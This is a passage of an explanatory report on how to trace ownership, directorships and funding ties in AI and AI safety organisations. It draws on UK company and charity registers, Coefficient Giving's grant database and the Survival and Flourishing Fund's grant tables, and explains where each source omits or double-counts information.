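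Since April 2016, UK companies have also had to name their "persons with significant control" (PSCs). Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a PSC may hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. The register gives each holding only as a band: over 25 and up to 50 percent, over 50 but under 75 percent, or 75 percent and above.

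Suppose an AI company has four shareholders with 30, 24, 24 and 22 percent. The PSC register would list only the first, unless one of the others had some further power. If a safety funder held one of the 24 percent stakes, an analyst could find it only in the shareholder list. Most venture investments are smaller than that, so the PSC register is a poor guide to who has invested in a start-up. It is better at showing that one company owns another.

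When the controller is itself a UK company, the register normally lists that company and not the people behind it. The analyst then has to look up each controller in turn until the chain reaches a person or an entity outside the UK.

### DeepMind and Anthropic in the register

Companies House lists one current controller of DeepMind Technologies, DeepMind Holdings Limited, which holds at least 75 percent of the votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held the same position until 4 November 2019, and its entry is now marked as ceased. A program that collected only active controllers would therefore miss Alphabet and Google at this step, although Alphabet still owns the whole group.

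DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names Google LLC as an intermediate parent that has promised financial support. All of the company's £1,325 million in revenue came from research and development for other companies in the group. Its whole workforce is contracted to other Alphabet companies, so DeepMind Technologies has no employees of its own.

The accounts name two directors, Kenneth H. Yi and Valentine A. Bohan, neither of whom is known for AI research. Yi also sits on the board of DeepMind Holdings. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page that republishes register data, lists a Valentine Anthony Bohan as a director of DeepMind Labs, a sister company, since July 2021. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) describes Koray Kavukcuoglu as DeepMind's chief, but he is not among the directors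 in the 2024 accounts, so board seats do not show who runs DeepMind.

Older filings are more informative. On 3 February 2014, just after Google bought DeepMind, Companies House received notice that the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had left the company's board. Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Nosek left at about the same time. Tallinn later became the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so his board seat is the only one of these five that links DeepMind to a major AI safety funder.

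These are the ties that the filings yield for DeepMind Technologies:

| Tie | Dates | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Holdings controls it | Since 4 November 2019 | PSC entry |
| Alphabet controlled it directly | Listed from 6 April 2016 to 4 November 2019 | Ceased PSC entry |
| Google LLC supports it financially | At least 12 months from July 2025 | Accounts |
| It shares a director, Yi, with DeepMind Holdings | Yi joined the Holdings board in August 2019 | Accounts and officer list |
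| It shares a director, Bohan, with DeepMind Labs | Bohan joined the Labs board in July 2021 | Accounts and officer list |
| Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman sat on its board | Until early 2014 | Old filings |
| Tallinn and Nosek sat on its board | Until early 2014 | Old filings |

Every current tie in the table is within Alphabet. The Tallinn tie is outside Alphabet, but it ended more than a decade ago, so a map without dates would make a leading safety funder look like a current DeepMind director. Alphabet's entry starts on 6 April 2016 because the PSC rules took effect that day, but Google had bought the company two years earlier. The list of filings gives the date Companies House received each form, while the form itself gives the exact date a director left.

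DeepMind Holdings and DeepMind Labs also share a company secretary, Abogado Nominees Limited. The firm serves many unrelated clients, so the shared secretary should not count as a tie between the two companies.

Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* gives the London address of Anthropic's UK company, its incorporation date of 19 January 2023 and its filing deadlines. It does not name the parent company or any people, but directors and controllers are listed on a separate page. If the US parent owns all the shares, as is usual for the UK arm of a foreign company, the shareholder list will name only the parent. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other investors own shares in the parent, which does not have to list its shareholders in Britain.

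### What the accounts leave out

The directors' report in DeepMind's 2024 accounts gives a total of £3.9 million for "academic donations and sponsorships", down from £14.4 million the year before, without listing any recipients. OpenAI's nonprofit had to name its main US grantees in its 2024 tax return. If a DeepMind donation went to a university safety group, an outsider would have to learn of it from the university or from the acknowledgements in a research paper.

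In September 2026 ministers proposed scrapping directors' reports, according to *Government to Scrap Directors' Reports in £450m Red Tape Cut* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The consultation, *Modernising corporate reporting* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), closed on 30 November. Unless the government moves the donations figure to another part of the accounts, companies could stop publishing even the total.

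Small companies can publish much less than DeepMind does. A company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million and no more than 50 employees. It can leave its profit and loss account out of its Companies House filing, which is known as filleting. An evaluator with 40 staff and £10 million a year from funders and AI companies could publish a balance sheet that shows its cash and debts but not its income. DeepMind filed small-company accounts for 2012 in October 2013, about three months before Google bought it.

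The government had planned to close part of this gap. ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026), from the accountants' professional body, reported in June that small companies would have to file a profit and loss account from April 2028 but could keep it off the public register. The government paused this requirement on 23 October. According to Companies House (2026), small companies will still be able to fillet their accounts after 1 April 2028 while ministers look for a way to combine company and tax filings.

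The reform will still require all companies to file their accounts through commercial software, in a machine-readable format, from April 2028. Strutt's *Companies House accounts filing changes* warns that charitable companies that prepare their own accounts could find this especially hard. Analysts will be able to extract figures from many companies at once, but will get no new information about donors.

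### Nonprofits and the Charity Commission

British nonprofits that form companies usually choose a company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. The confirmation statement therefore lists no owners, and it does not name the members either.

The PSC rules still apply, sometimes with odd results. In many nonprofits the directors are the only members and have one vote each. If there are four members, each has exactly 25 percent of the votes, which is not enough to make anyone a PSC, and the company has to state that it has none. If a director's departure reduces the membership to three, each remaining member has a third of the votes and the register will name all three as PSCs, even though nobody has gained any shares or money.

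The Charity Commission keeps a separate register of charities in England and Wales. It lists each charity's trustees, their appointment dates and any other registered charities they help to run. It also shows several years of income and spending, and all but the smallest charities must submit full accounts, which anyone can download. The whole register is free to download, and entries for charitable companies include their company numbers, so an analyst can match them to the company register without relying on names. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity registers.

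The full accounts largely make up for filleting. A charitable company that publishes little at Companies House still has to report its income to the Commission, usually within ten months of the end of its financial year. Accounting rules also require charities to include notes on dealings with trustees and on money donors have restricted to a particular purpose. Charities often name these restricted funds after the funder, so the notes identify it. But charities don't have to list their donors, and a safety nonprofit that gets most of its money from one foundation can report it all as "donations and grants".

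Effective Ventures Foundation, formerly the Centre for Effective Altruism, shows how the two registers fit together. It is a company limited by guarantee (number 07962181) and a registered charity (number 1149828), and it long served as the legal home of several projects, among them the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for AI safety. The ties it yields are as follows:

- Directors and trustees: Companies House lists past and present directors, while the Charity Commission's page lists only current trustees. One former director, Tasha McCauley, served on OpenAI's nonprofit board at the same time, which links the charity to an AI company. OpenAI's tax returns give no month of birth, so an analyst needs another source to confirm that the two entries refer to the same person.
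- Owners: there are none, because the company has no shares.
- Grants received: the accounts give totals, along with any funders that the charity chose to name.
- Projects: the LTFF has no entry of its own in either register, so its grants belong legally to the foundation that housed it.

Some charities are not companies. A charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form created for charities, registers only with the Charity Commission, so a Companies House search will not find its trustees. The Charity Commission's trustee entries also omit month of birth, which makes it harder to distinguish people with the same name.

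### False entries and the new identity checks

For most of its history, Companies House accepted companies' filings without checking the identities of the people named in them. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness analysed the PSC register and found about 4,000 controllers listed as under two years old and more than 335,000 companies that said they had no controller. Many of those ages were probably typing errors, and a company can lawfully have no PSC, like the nonprofit with four members, but the registrar had not checked either kind of entry. One reason Companies House has given for the new checks is to keep fictional and dead people off the register.

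Identity checks for company directors became compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove their identity before they take office, for example with a passport or driving licence. Existing directors had to do so by their company's next confirmation statement, during a transition that ended on 17 November 2026. The rules also cover charity trustees who are directors of a company limited by guarantee (Sowden, 2026, *Mandatory Identity verification for Companies House*).

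Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported on 18 November that around 90 percent of live companies had complied with identity verification. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, put the share a week earlier at 88.1 percent, with another 11.4 percent on a path to compliance or enforcement. Anyone who holds more than one role is counted more than once in the 12.18 million verified appointments.

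The 88.1 percent covers only requirements linked to the confirmation statement, which apply mainly to directors. Controllers have separate deadlines, and those who are not also directors must verify in the first two weeks of their birth month. The separate figures for directors and controllers are older and much lower. At the end of June 2026, 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controllers had given Companies House proof of a verified identity, according to PKF Francis Clark's *Companies House identity verification* (2026). Both shares must have risen since, because the deadline was still months away. In August, ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026) reported that the registrar was having particular trouble with controllers. Many people who are both director and controller did not realise that they had to enter their code twice.

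Directors who miss the deadline to verify their identity stay on the register. One of the first three people convicted, in September 2026, had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts for months without verifying. She was fined £166, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Companies House plans to put notes on the entries of people who are overdue but has not said when. Until then, a reader can check a company's "People" page, which shows, for each role, whether the person has verified or when they are due to.

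The most useful result of the checks so far, for someone mapping ties, may be better data. They have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details and exposed 14,000 wrong addresses for PSCs. People cannot link their code until the date of birth on the register matches the one on their passport, which makes the month of birth safer to match on.

The identity checks confirm that a named person exists and has taken responsibility for the role. They do not test whether that person controls the company or whether the company has left out anyone who does. They also do not yet cover controllers that are companies. Yi and Bohan, as directors of DeepMind Technologies, must prove who they are, but the company's only listed controller, DeepMind Holdings, does not have to.

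## Coefficient Giving's grant database

British registers rarely name donors, and US public charities can keep theirs private, so the easiest way to learn who funds an AI safety group is often to check the funder's website. Coefficient Giving's grant list matters more than other funders' lists because Coefficient Giving gives the most to AI safety. For example, it is tied to Redwood Research by a $36 million grant, as Stan reported. But Coefficient Giving chooses what to publish, and it has changed its rules several times since 2016. Pages published before November 2025 use its old name, Open Philanthropy.

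### What an entry contains

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization divides its work among funds for different causes, and each fund has its own database. An entry lists the recipient, amount and date, and its fund indicates the cause. Someone collecting AI safety grants needs entries from both the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund also supports work on other dangers, so some of its entries have little to do with AI.

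Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it listed its grants for every cause in one database. Each entry gave the grant's title, organisation name, focus area, amount and date, and readers could work from a spreadsheet of the whole list. In the forum thread *has your organisation lost funding due to the good ventures*, one user gave the spreadsheet for 2024 to a language model and asked it questions. The database also included impact investments, so not every payment in it was a gift.

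Filtering by the old focus areas can leave out relevant grants. In early 2025 the funder listed $2,344,072 for ERA's AI fellowships and $209,765 for the Cambridge AI Safety Hub under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A search limited to "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would miss both. The funder has since split the capacity-building work between the two current funds, so anyone comparing years has to reclassify these grants one by one.

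Other sites copy the data. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, a page on a single grant, lists 2,625 other grants from the same funder across all causes. Manifund's *Trace* also includes the AI safety grants. These copies are convenient to search, but they can't be used to verify the original because they repeat what Coefficient Giving published.

### Why a tax return can name a different giver

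Coefficient Giving selects grants, but other legal entities usually pay them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the staff who investigate and recommend grants typically work for Coefficient Giving LLC, while researchers typically work for a nonprofit called Coefficient Giving Research. Neither body makes grants. The main payers are as follows:

| Payer | What it is | Where US tax records should show the grant |
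|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Its Form 990-PF, with the recipient's name |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) and National Philanthropic Trust (NPT) | Public charities that hold donor-advised funds for Coefficient Giving | The charity's Schedule I, or Schedule F for a foreign recipient |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity that houses funds with several donors | Its own Schedule I or F |
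| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Social welfare organisation, which can lobby more freely than a charity | Its own Schedule I or F |

The public lists don't identify the payer of each grant. The fund named in an entry is a programme that can draw on several payers. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. If Good Ventures paid, its tax return will name Mila, but if NPT paid, its Schedule F will probably show only a research grant somewhere in North America. In that case, the funder's own list would be the easiest place to find both the funder and the recipient.

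The opposite problem arises when both records name the recipient. A program that combined them could draw ties to the recipient from both Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and count the money twice. An analyst can avoid this by recording a single grant, with Coefficient Giving as the adviser and Good Ventures as the payer. Good Ventures isn't a separate source of judgement. It had no employees in 2025 and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

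Grants paid from the donor-advised funds are harder to match because SVCF also holds accounts for many other donors, who can recommend AI safety grants too. In its answers to grantees' questions, Coefficient Giving writes that SVCF "only makes grants in this area at our recommendation", but that may not be true of AI safety as a whole. Before attributing an AI safety grant on SVCF's return to Coefficient Giving, an analyst should therefore check that the amount and year fit an entry in the database.

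Some recipients have a reason to prefer this harder route. US charities generally have to show that enough of their money comes from the public, or the IRS will treat them as private foundations. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support, while money from Good Ventures or the Action Fund does not.

Coefficient Giving says the paying entities have approved more than 99 percent of its recommendations, so a recommendation nearly always leads to a payment. The lack of a recommendation is harder to interpret. Under *lukeprog's quick takes*, a set of forum posts by one of the funder's grantmakers, a commenter argued that people should stop using the phrase "OP is funding X". The commenter wrote that Good Ventures almost never refused a grant in the past, so a group that got no recommendation had probably failed the staff's own comparison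 with other groups. If Good Ventures has ruled out a whole area of work, the lack of a recommendation in that area no longer suggests this.

The website also shows ties that tax returns would not. The board of Coefficient Giving LLC consists of Tuna, Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An ordinary company of this kind does not file a Form 990, so Hassenfeld's seat would not appear in Part VII of any return. He is not on the board of Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit that does have to file.

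The database does not cover everything that Moskovitz puts money into. His investment in Anthropic, for example, did not go through Open Philanthropy.

### Which grants appear, and when

Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months of making the grant, though it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. It says its databases contain "the vast majority" of its grants, and that in rare cases it leaves one out because publication could endanger the recipient, invade someone's privacy or make the work much less effective.

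Earlier guidance from Open Philanthropy gives examples: some recipients live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects, some work on contentious political issues where opponents could use the information to prepare, and some ask for privacy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, added that people might misread a grant that takes a long time to explain, or harass the funder's staff. He expected the funder to delay publication in such cases until it had decided how to talk about the grant.

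The missing names of individual recipients are a larger gap for mapping people. In 2023 the funder stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages, though it kept the amounts and focus areas. Maps of the same grants could therefore differ depending on whether they use a copy of the database from 2022 or 2024. The database also omits most contracts, except those that resemble grants, such as contracts for publicly available research.

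One entry can also cover several grants. The old list has one line of $580,236 for Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, but the written summary shows that this was the total of two grants. The entry for a project on "situational awareness" in AI models names only AI Safety Support in its title, but the money went to three legal entities: AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A program that relied on the title would record one tie instead of three and attribute all the money to AI Safety Support. The entry does not show how much each entity received.

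Amounts can also change after publication. Coefficient Giving revised the amount of a grant to ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, in May 2025, and the figure for the situational awareness project in September. It helps to record the date of any downloaded copy.

### Is withholding really rare?

Some readers believe the funder leaves more out of the database than it admits. In the most specific complaint, a reader found only about $350 million in the database for 2021, 22 percent less than the roughly $450 million Open Philanthropy had reported giving away that year.

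The funder's staff replied that they were still publishing the 2021 grants and that most of the missing ones came from late in the year. A few were unusual, such as a grant that the funder would publish only after making a second payment a year later. The staff also said they published political giving the same way as other giving. The publication delay plausibly explains most of the gap, and a reader could test this by adding up the 2021 entries again now. The staff did not say how much of its giving the funder had permanently withheld from the database.

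Open Philanthropy used to say it published "almost all" grants, but Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, says only that "many grants are published". The weaker wording may reflect legal caution, because a privacy policy has to warn applicants about what could happen to their information without promising that it will.

Even if the funder publishes the vast majority of its grants, the unpublished ones could account for a large share of the money. Suppose it published 226 grants worth $409 million and left out ten worth $20 million each. The database would then include 96 percent of the grants but only 67 percent of the money. The $36 million for Redwood Research shows that the funder makes grants of this size, but no public record shows whether it has left any out.

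The database is also probably least complete on political advocacy, because the funder's reasons for secrecy apply to advocacy more often than to, say, a university's research on how neural networks work. Journalists who write about an AI safety network are often most interested in advocacy.

Researchers can partly check the database for omissions against Good Ventures' tax return, Form 990-PF. If the return lists an AI safety group that the database omits, the grant may not have been published yet, may be part of a grouped entry or may have been withheld. Karnofsky also said that staff sometimes advised Good Ventures on grants outside the funder's focus areas, and that the funder did not intend to include these in the database. Research papers are a less reliable check because Coefficient Giving lets grantees choose whether to acknowledge its support.

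### How much is visible

Manifund's bulletin counted 226 public AI safety grants for 2025 across the two funds, worth about $400 million ($409 million in the November edition). Manifund could not establish how much Coefficient Giving gave without publishing it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving at over $1 billion, but subtracting the AI safety grants from this total reveals little because it also includes malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Estimating the unpublished amount would require subtracting every fund's 2025 entries from the total, and the remainder would still include late entries.

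The number of grants is probably higher than the database's 226 entries. According to the letter, the technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025. If each of those had its own entry, only about 25 entries would be left for AI policy, training programmes and everything else in the two funds, and they would have to average about $10 million. The AI policy and training grants in the old list were mostly far smaller, and even the one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends was $3.6 million. More likely, the database groups many small technical grants or leaves some out.

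The $409 million also differs from what AI safety groups received in 2025, because it counts multi-year grants in full. Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces an entry that lists $28,675,000 for FAR.AI under September 2025, although the grant runs for three years. BlueDot's $25.6 million grant also covers three years, and together the two make up 13 percent of the year's total. If the funder pays them in equal yearly instalments, the two groups would get about $18 million of the $54 million in the first year. Tax returns might show the payments year by year, so their figures for 2025 could differ from the database's even when both are accurate.

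### What map-makers lost in mid-2025

From 2012 until mid-2025, the funder wrote a short page about most grants. Those pages are still online, but newer grants generally have only a database entry. The change was gradual, and the FAR.AI entry still described the grant's purpose and length.

The funder began publishing less detail much earlier, in 2016, when Karnofsky announced that it would no longer write at length about every grant. He argued that its reasons for giving had become harder to explain and that most useful criticism came from specialists rather than general readers. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken him more than 70 hours. Staff had also begun to write separate internal and public documents, so each public page meant extra work.

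Even the one-paragraph summaries that followed often changed the meaning of a tie. These examples date from around early 2025:

| Recipient and amount | What the summary added |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, $1,866,559 | This was an "exit grant", meant to cover about one year of operations |
| RAND Corporation, $6,000,000 | RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it and chose the Technology and Security Policy Center; Trevor Levin recommended the gift |
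| University of Oxford, $264,666 | The money was for two years of work on protecting AI systems from theft, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin |
| London Initiative for Safe AI, $739,105 | The grant was £563,600, and the funder had also supported the group in November 2023 |

The funder was ending its support for the Center for AI Safety, but someone who saw only the first amount might conclude that the relationship was growing. The Oxford summary links the grant to two people at a university that employs thousands. The sum in pounds makes the London grant easier to find in British accounts, because the dollar figure depends on one day's exchange rate. For grants since mid-2025, an analyst often has to look for such details in the recipient's announcements. For example, FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement of more than $30 million in commitments probably refers mostly to the grant dated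 four months earlier.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The funder's page on its 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how much a long write-up could reveal. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support, $10 million a year for three years, in return for what it called a partnership. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

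The funder argued that this access mattered more than the money. It thought OpenAI might become extremely important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and wanted to encourage safety research there. Hoffman (2017) used the same information to question the decision in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He calculated that the grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, and suggested that the two organisations were mainly lending each other credibility.

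The page ended with a section disclosing personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Good Ventures published its own page about the grant without these disclosures.

| Tie in 2017 | Open Philanthropy's page | Good Ventures' page | OpenAI's tax returns |
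|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million grant | Yes | Yes | No, as donors can stay unnamed |
| Karnofsky's board seat | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without his job at Open Philanthropy |
| Amodei and Christiano as the funder's advisers | Yes | No | No |
| Shared house and engagement | Yes | No | No |

Neither funder's page shows who paid. Good Ventures wrote that Open Philanthropy had awarded the grant, while Open Philanthropy wrote that it had recommended it. To find out, an analyst would have to look for yearly payments of about $10 million to OpenAI in the tax returns of Good Ventures and the charities that held donor-advised funds. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before publication, so both sides had seen its account of the partnership.

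Grant pages today are unlikely to include such disclosures. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It explained that its view of what was important to share had changed and that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand a grant.

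Staff still have to report relationships internally. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grant investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the grant. Outsiders cannot see the lists or the decisions, so the lack of a disclosure on a grant page is not evidence that no relationship existed.

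The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they act as board observers or give detailed feedback instead. An observer can attend meetings without being a director, so would not normally be listed in Part VII of a US tax return or among the directors at Companies House. Karnofsky would not have appeared in five years of OpenAI's tax returns if he had been a board observer instead of a director.

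## Grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a table on its home page of the grants recommended in its rounds since 2019. Each row lists the donor, the project and the legal entity due to receive the money, whereas Coefficient Giving's database lists the recipient but not the body that paid. SFF's amounts are recommendations, and the recipient may have received more or less. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also publish grant lists. Both appear in SFF's table, the LTFF as a recipient and FLI first as a recipient and later as a donor.

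### Who pays an SFF grant

SFF is a website that organises applications and evaluations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn. It does not distribute any grants itself, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) explains in its answers to applicants. The money takes one of three routes:

| Route | Typical recipients | Where US tax records should show the grant |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) | Charities and universities | SVCF's Schedule I, or Schedule F for a foreign recipient |
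| Other donor-advised funds | Some charities | The return of the charity that holds the account |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) | Companies, and grants that SFF makes without an application | Nowhere, because SFC is a company and files no Form 990 |

SFC is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Its main client is Tallinn, and it builds the software that SFF uses. When SFC pays a start-up, SFF's table may be the only public record of the grant.

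An analyst who works from tax returns can attribute grants made through the first route to the wrong funder. SVCF also holds donor-advised funds for Coefficient Giving, so the analyst has to compare any AI safety grant on SVCF's Schedule I with both funders' lists.

SFF's table doesn't cover all of Tallinn's giving either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him as a backer of the AI Safety Fund, but no row in SFF's table records a payment to it. A map built from the table alone would omit his tie to the four AI companies that also paid into the fund.

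### How the panel arrives at an amount

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For each round, it recruits a panel of outside evaluators, called Recommenders, who read the applications and estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. The donor makes a similar estimate of how far to trust each Recommender. Software then simulates how the Recommenders would spend the donor's money.

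Suppose a panel member has $150,000 to allocate between two groups. The member gives the first dollar to Group X a value of 1, falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For Group Y the value starts at 0.6 and reaches zero at $300,000. The software gives money to whichever group has the higher value at that moment, until the next dollar is worth the same at both. If *x* and *y* are the two grants in thousands of dollars, then

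1 − *x*/200 = 0.6 × (1 − *y*/300), with *x* + *y* = 150.

The solution gives $100,000 to X and $50,000 to Y, at which point the next dollar is worth 0.5 at either group. A second member who sees no value in X or Y can still send money to a third group, Z. One enthusiastic member is therefore enough to get a group recommended for funding, and SFF warns that its recommendations do not represent the panel's average opinion. In 2025, at least two members publicly disowned the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation stood.

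An SFF grant is therefore weak evidence of a tie between the recipient and the whole panel. It is better evidence of a tie to one or two members, but SFF does not publish who recommended what.

The panel changes every round, and some members stay anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve members, three of them anonymous. Six served on the Main Track, three on a track for work on "freedom" and three on a track for work on "fairness". Of the nine named members, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman had also served in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

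Donors make the final decisions. Tallinn could adjust the amounts in 2025, and donors may also make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2024 SFF added an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Its 2024 grants in the table total about $16.6 million, nearly as much as the $19.86 million main round, and include $4 million for Mila, the Montreal institute that Open Philanthropy also supported. The table has no Initiative Committee rows for 2025 or 2026. The committee may have stopped making grants, but SFF warns that recent recommendations might not be listed yet.

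### Reading the table column by column

The **Source** column names the donor, but the same donor can appear under several labels. Many rows from 2019 and 2020 list "SFF DAF", SFF's donor-advised fund. SFF's first $2 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received it from Tallinn. In the second round of 2020, FLI has one row for $23,000 from "SFF DAF" and another for $347,000 from "Jaan Tallinn". A program would record two donors, although most or all of the money probably came from Tallinn.

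Some rounds have other donors, including Jed McCaleb, Blake Borgeson and FLI. When a row has two donors, it lists their two amounts in the same order as their names.

**Organisation.** This is the project that applied, which may be a charity, company, university laboratory or individual. A project can have more than one row in a round. AISafety Info has two in 2026, both with the same sponsor and purpose. The Initiative Committee's list for 2024 has two identical rows of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, who was prototyping hardware controls for AI chips. These could be two payments or one entered twice, and an analyst would need the payer's records to find out.

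SFF rounds most grant amounts to the nearest $1,000, so they will rarely match a tax return to the dollar. A double dagger marks money that depends on the recipient raising funds elsewhere.

The **Receiving charity** column is the most useful one for matching SFF's table to official records, because it names the legal entity that should appear on the payer's tax return. A grantee's entity can change often. For Apollo Research, which tests AI models, the entry was "N/A" in late 2023, Rethink Priorities in 2024 and Apollo Research PBC in 2026. A search of US tax returns for "Apollo Research" would miss the 2024 grant of $251,000, because the money was due to go to Rethink Priorities, a separate charity that acted as Apollo's sponsor.

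One charity can also receive grants for many projects. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, and listed Lightcone as the receiving charity for four other projects, with recommendations totalling $1,197,000. If all the money was paid, a tax return would show all of it going to Lightcone, though almost half was for other people's projects. Ashgro, the sponsor that specialises in AI safety, receives money for even more projects.

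Nearly every entry in the Purpose column is "General support", sometimes followed by the project's name, so the column rarely shows what the money was for. It also doesn't separate AI safety grants from SFF's other grants, which in 2026 include $1,358,000 for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies. Manifund's bulletin lists SFF's AI safety giving for 2026 as $64 million, but that is the total for the whole main round, so the figure must be somewhat too high.

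SFF's home page and its announcements sometimes disagree. For the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2025 grant, the home page lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the receiving charity, but the announcement lists the Centre's own corporation. A $100,000 grant paid through Sentinel Research is listed under "Epistemic Garden" on one page and "Open Memetics Institute" on the other. SFF says that sponsors and other details can change after a round, but the pages don't show which version is current.

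The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $21.29 million for the second round of 2023, but the rows on the home page add up to about $11.2 million. Most of the gap is $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded and asked SFF to include. The two programmes ran at the same time with different panels and similar applicants, and SFF had to decide which to credit when both recommended the same group. Anyone comparing SFF's totals over time should either exclude the Lightspeed money from 2023 or find a list of Lightspeed's grants and add it to the table.

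### Why a listed amount may never be paid

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025. When it announced the results, the money stood as follows:

| Status | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended, not yet paid | $18.42m |
| Matching pledges, payable only if the recipient raised other money | $8.83m |
| Already paid as speculation grants | $6.15m |
| Approved as speculation grants, not yet paid | $0.05m |
| Approved as speculation grants, but also dependent on matching | $0.88m |
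| **Total recommended** | **$34.33m** |

Only 18 percent had reached the recipients, and another 28 percent depended on other donors. SFF added that some recommended grants might fall through if Tallinn found them too difficult to pay. SFF generally doesn't track grantees after a grant, so its table doesn't prove that the grants were paid.

Under a matching pledge, Tallinn promises to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a maximum. The applicant chooses the rate and the deadline. Lightcone's pledge of up to $500,000 had a rate of 0.25, or 25 cents for every outside dollar, so it had to raise $2 million by 31 March 2026 to receive the full amount. If it had raised $1.2 million, it would have received $300,000. The 29 pledges from that round had rates from 0.25 to 3, and the recipients would have needed about $15.4 million from other donors to receive the full $8.83 million. Applicants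 who accepted matching terms got a boost in the evaluation.

The home page marks conditional money but omits the rates and deadlines, which are in the announcement. It also lists larger conditional amounts than the announcement for three recipients. For Lightcone, it lists $650,000 instead of $500,000, and the $150,000 difference equals Lightcone's speculation grant. The home page seems to also include speculation grants that depended on matching.

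Speculation grants are advances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 people, called Speculators, who can each approve grants from a budget averaging around $500,000. Tallinn supplies the money. If an applicant has already received *Y* dollars this way and the panel later recommends *Z* dollars in total, the applicant should get a further

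max(0, *Z* − *Y*).

Most recipients therefore end up with *Z*, as the table indicates. But if the advance was larger than the panel's recommendation, they keep the advance. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 in advance, and the panel then recommended $289,000. The home page lists only the recommendation, which is $144,911 too low. Seven recipients kept larger advances in 2025, for a total of $0.59 million more than the panel recommended. That brought the amount SFF expected donors to pay to $34.92 million, which is probably the source of Manifund's figure of $35 million for the year. The $34.92 million total assumes that every recipient met its matching conditions.

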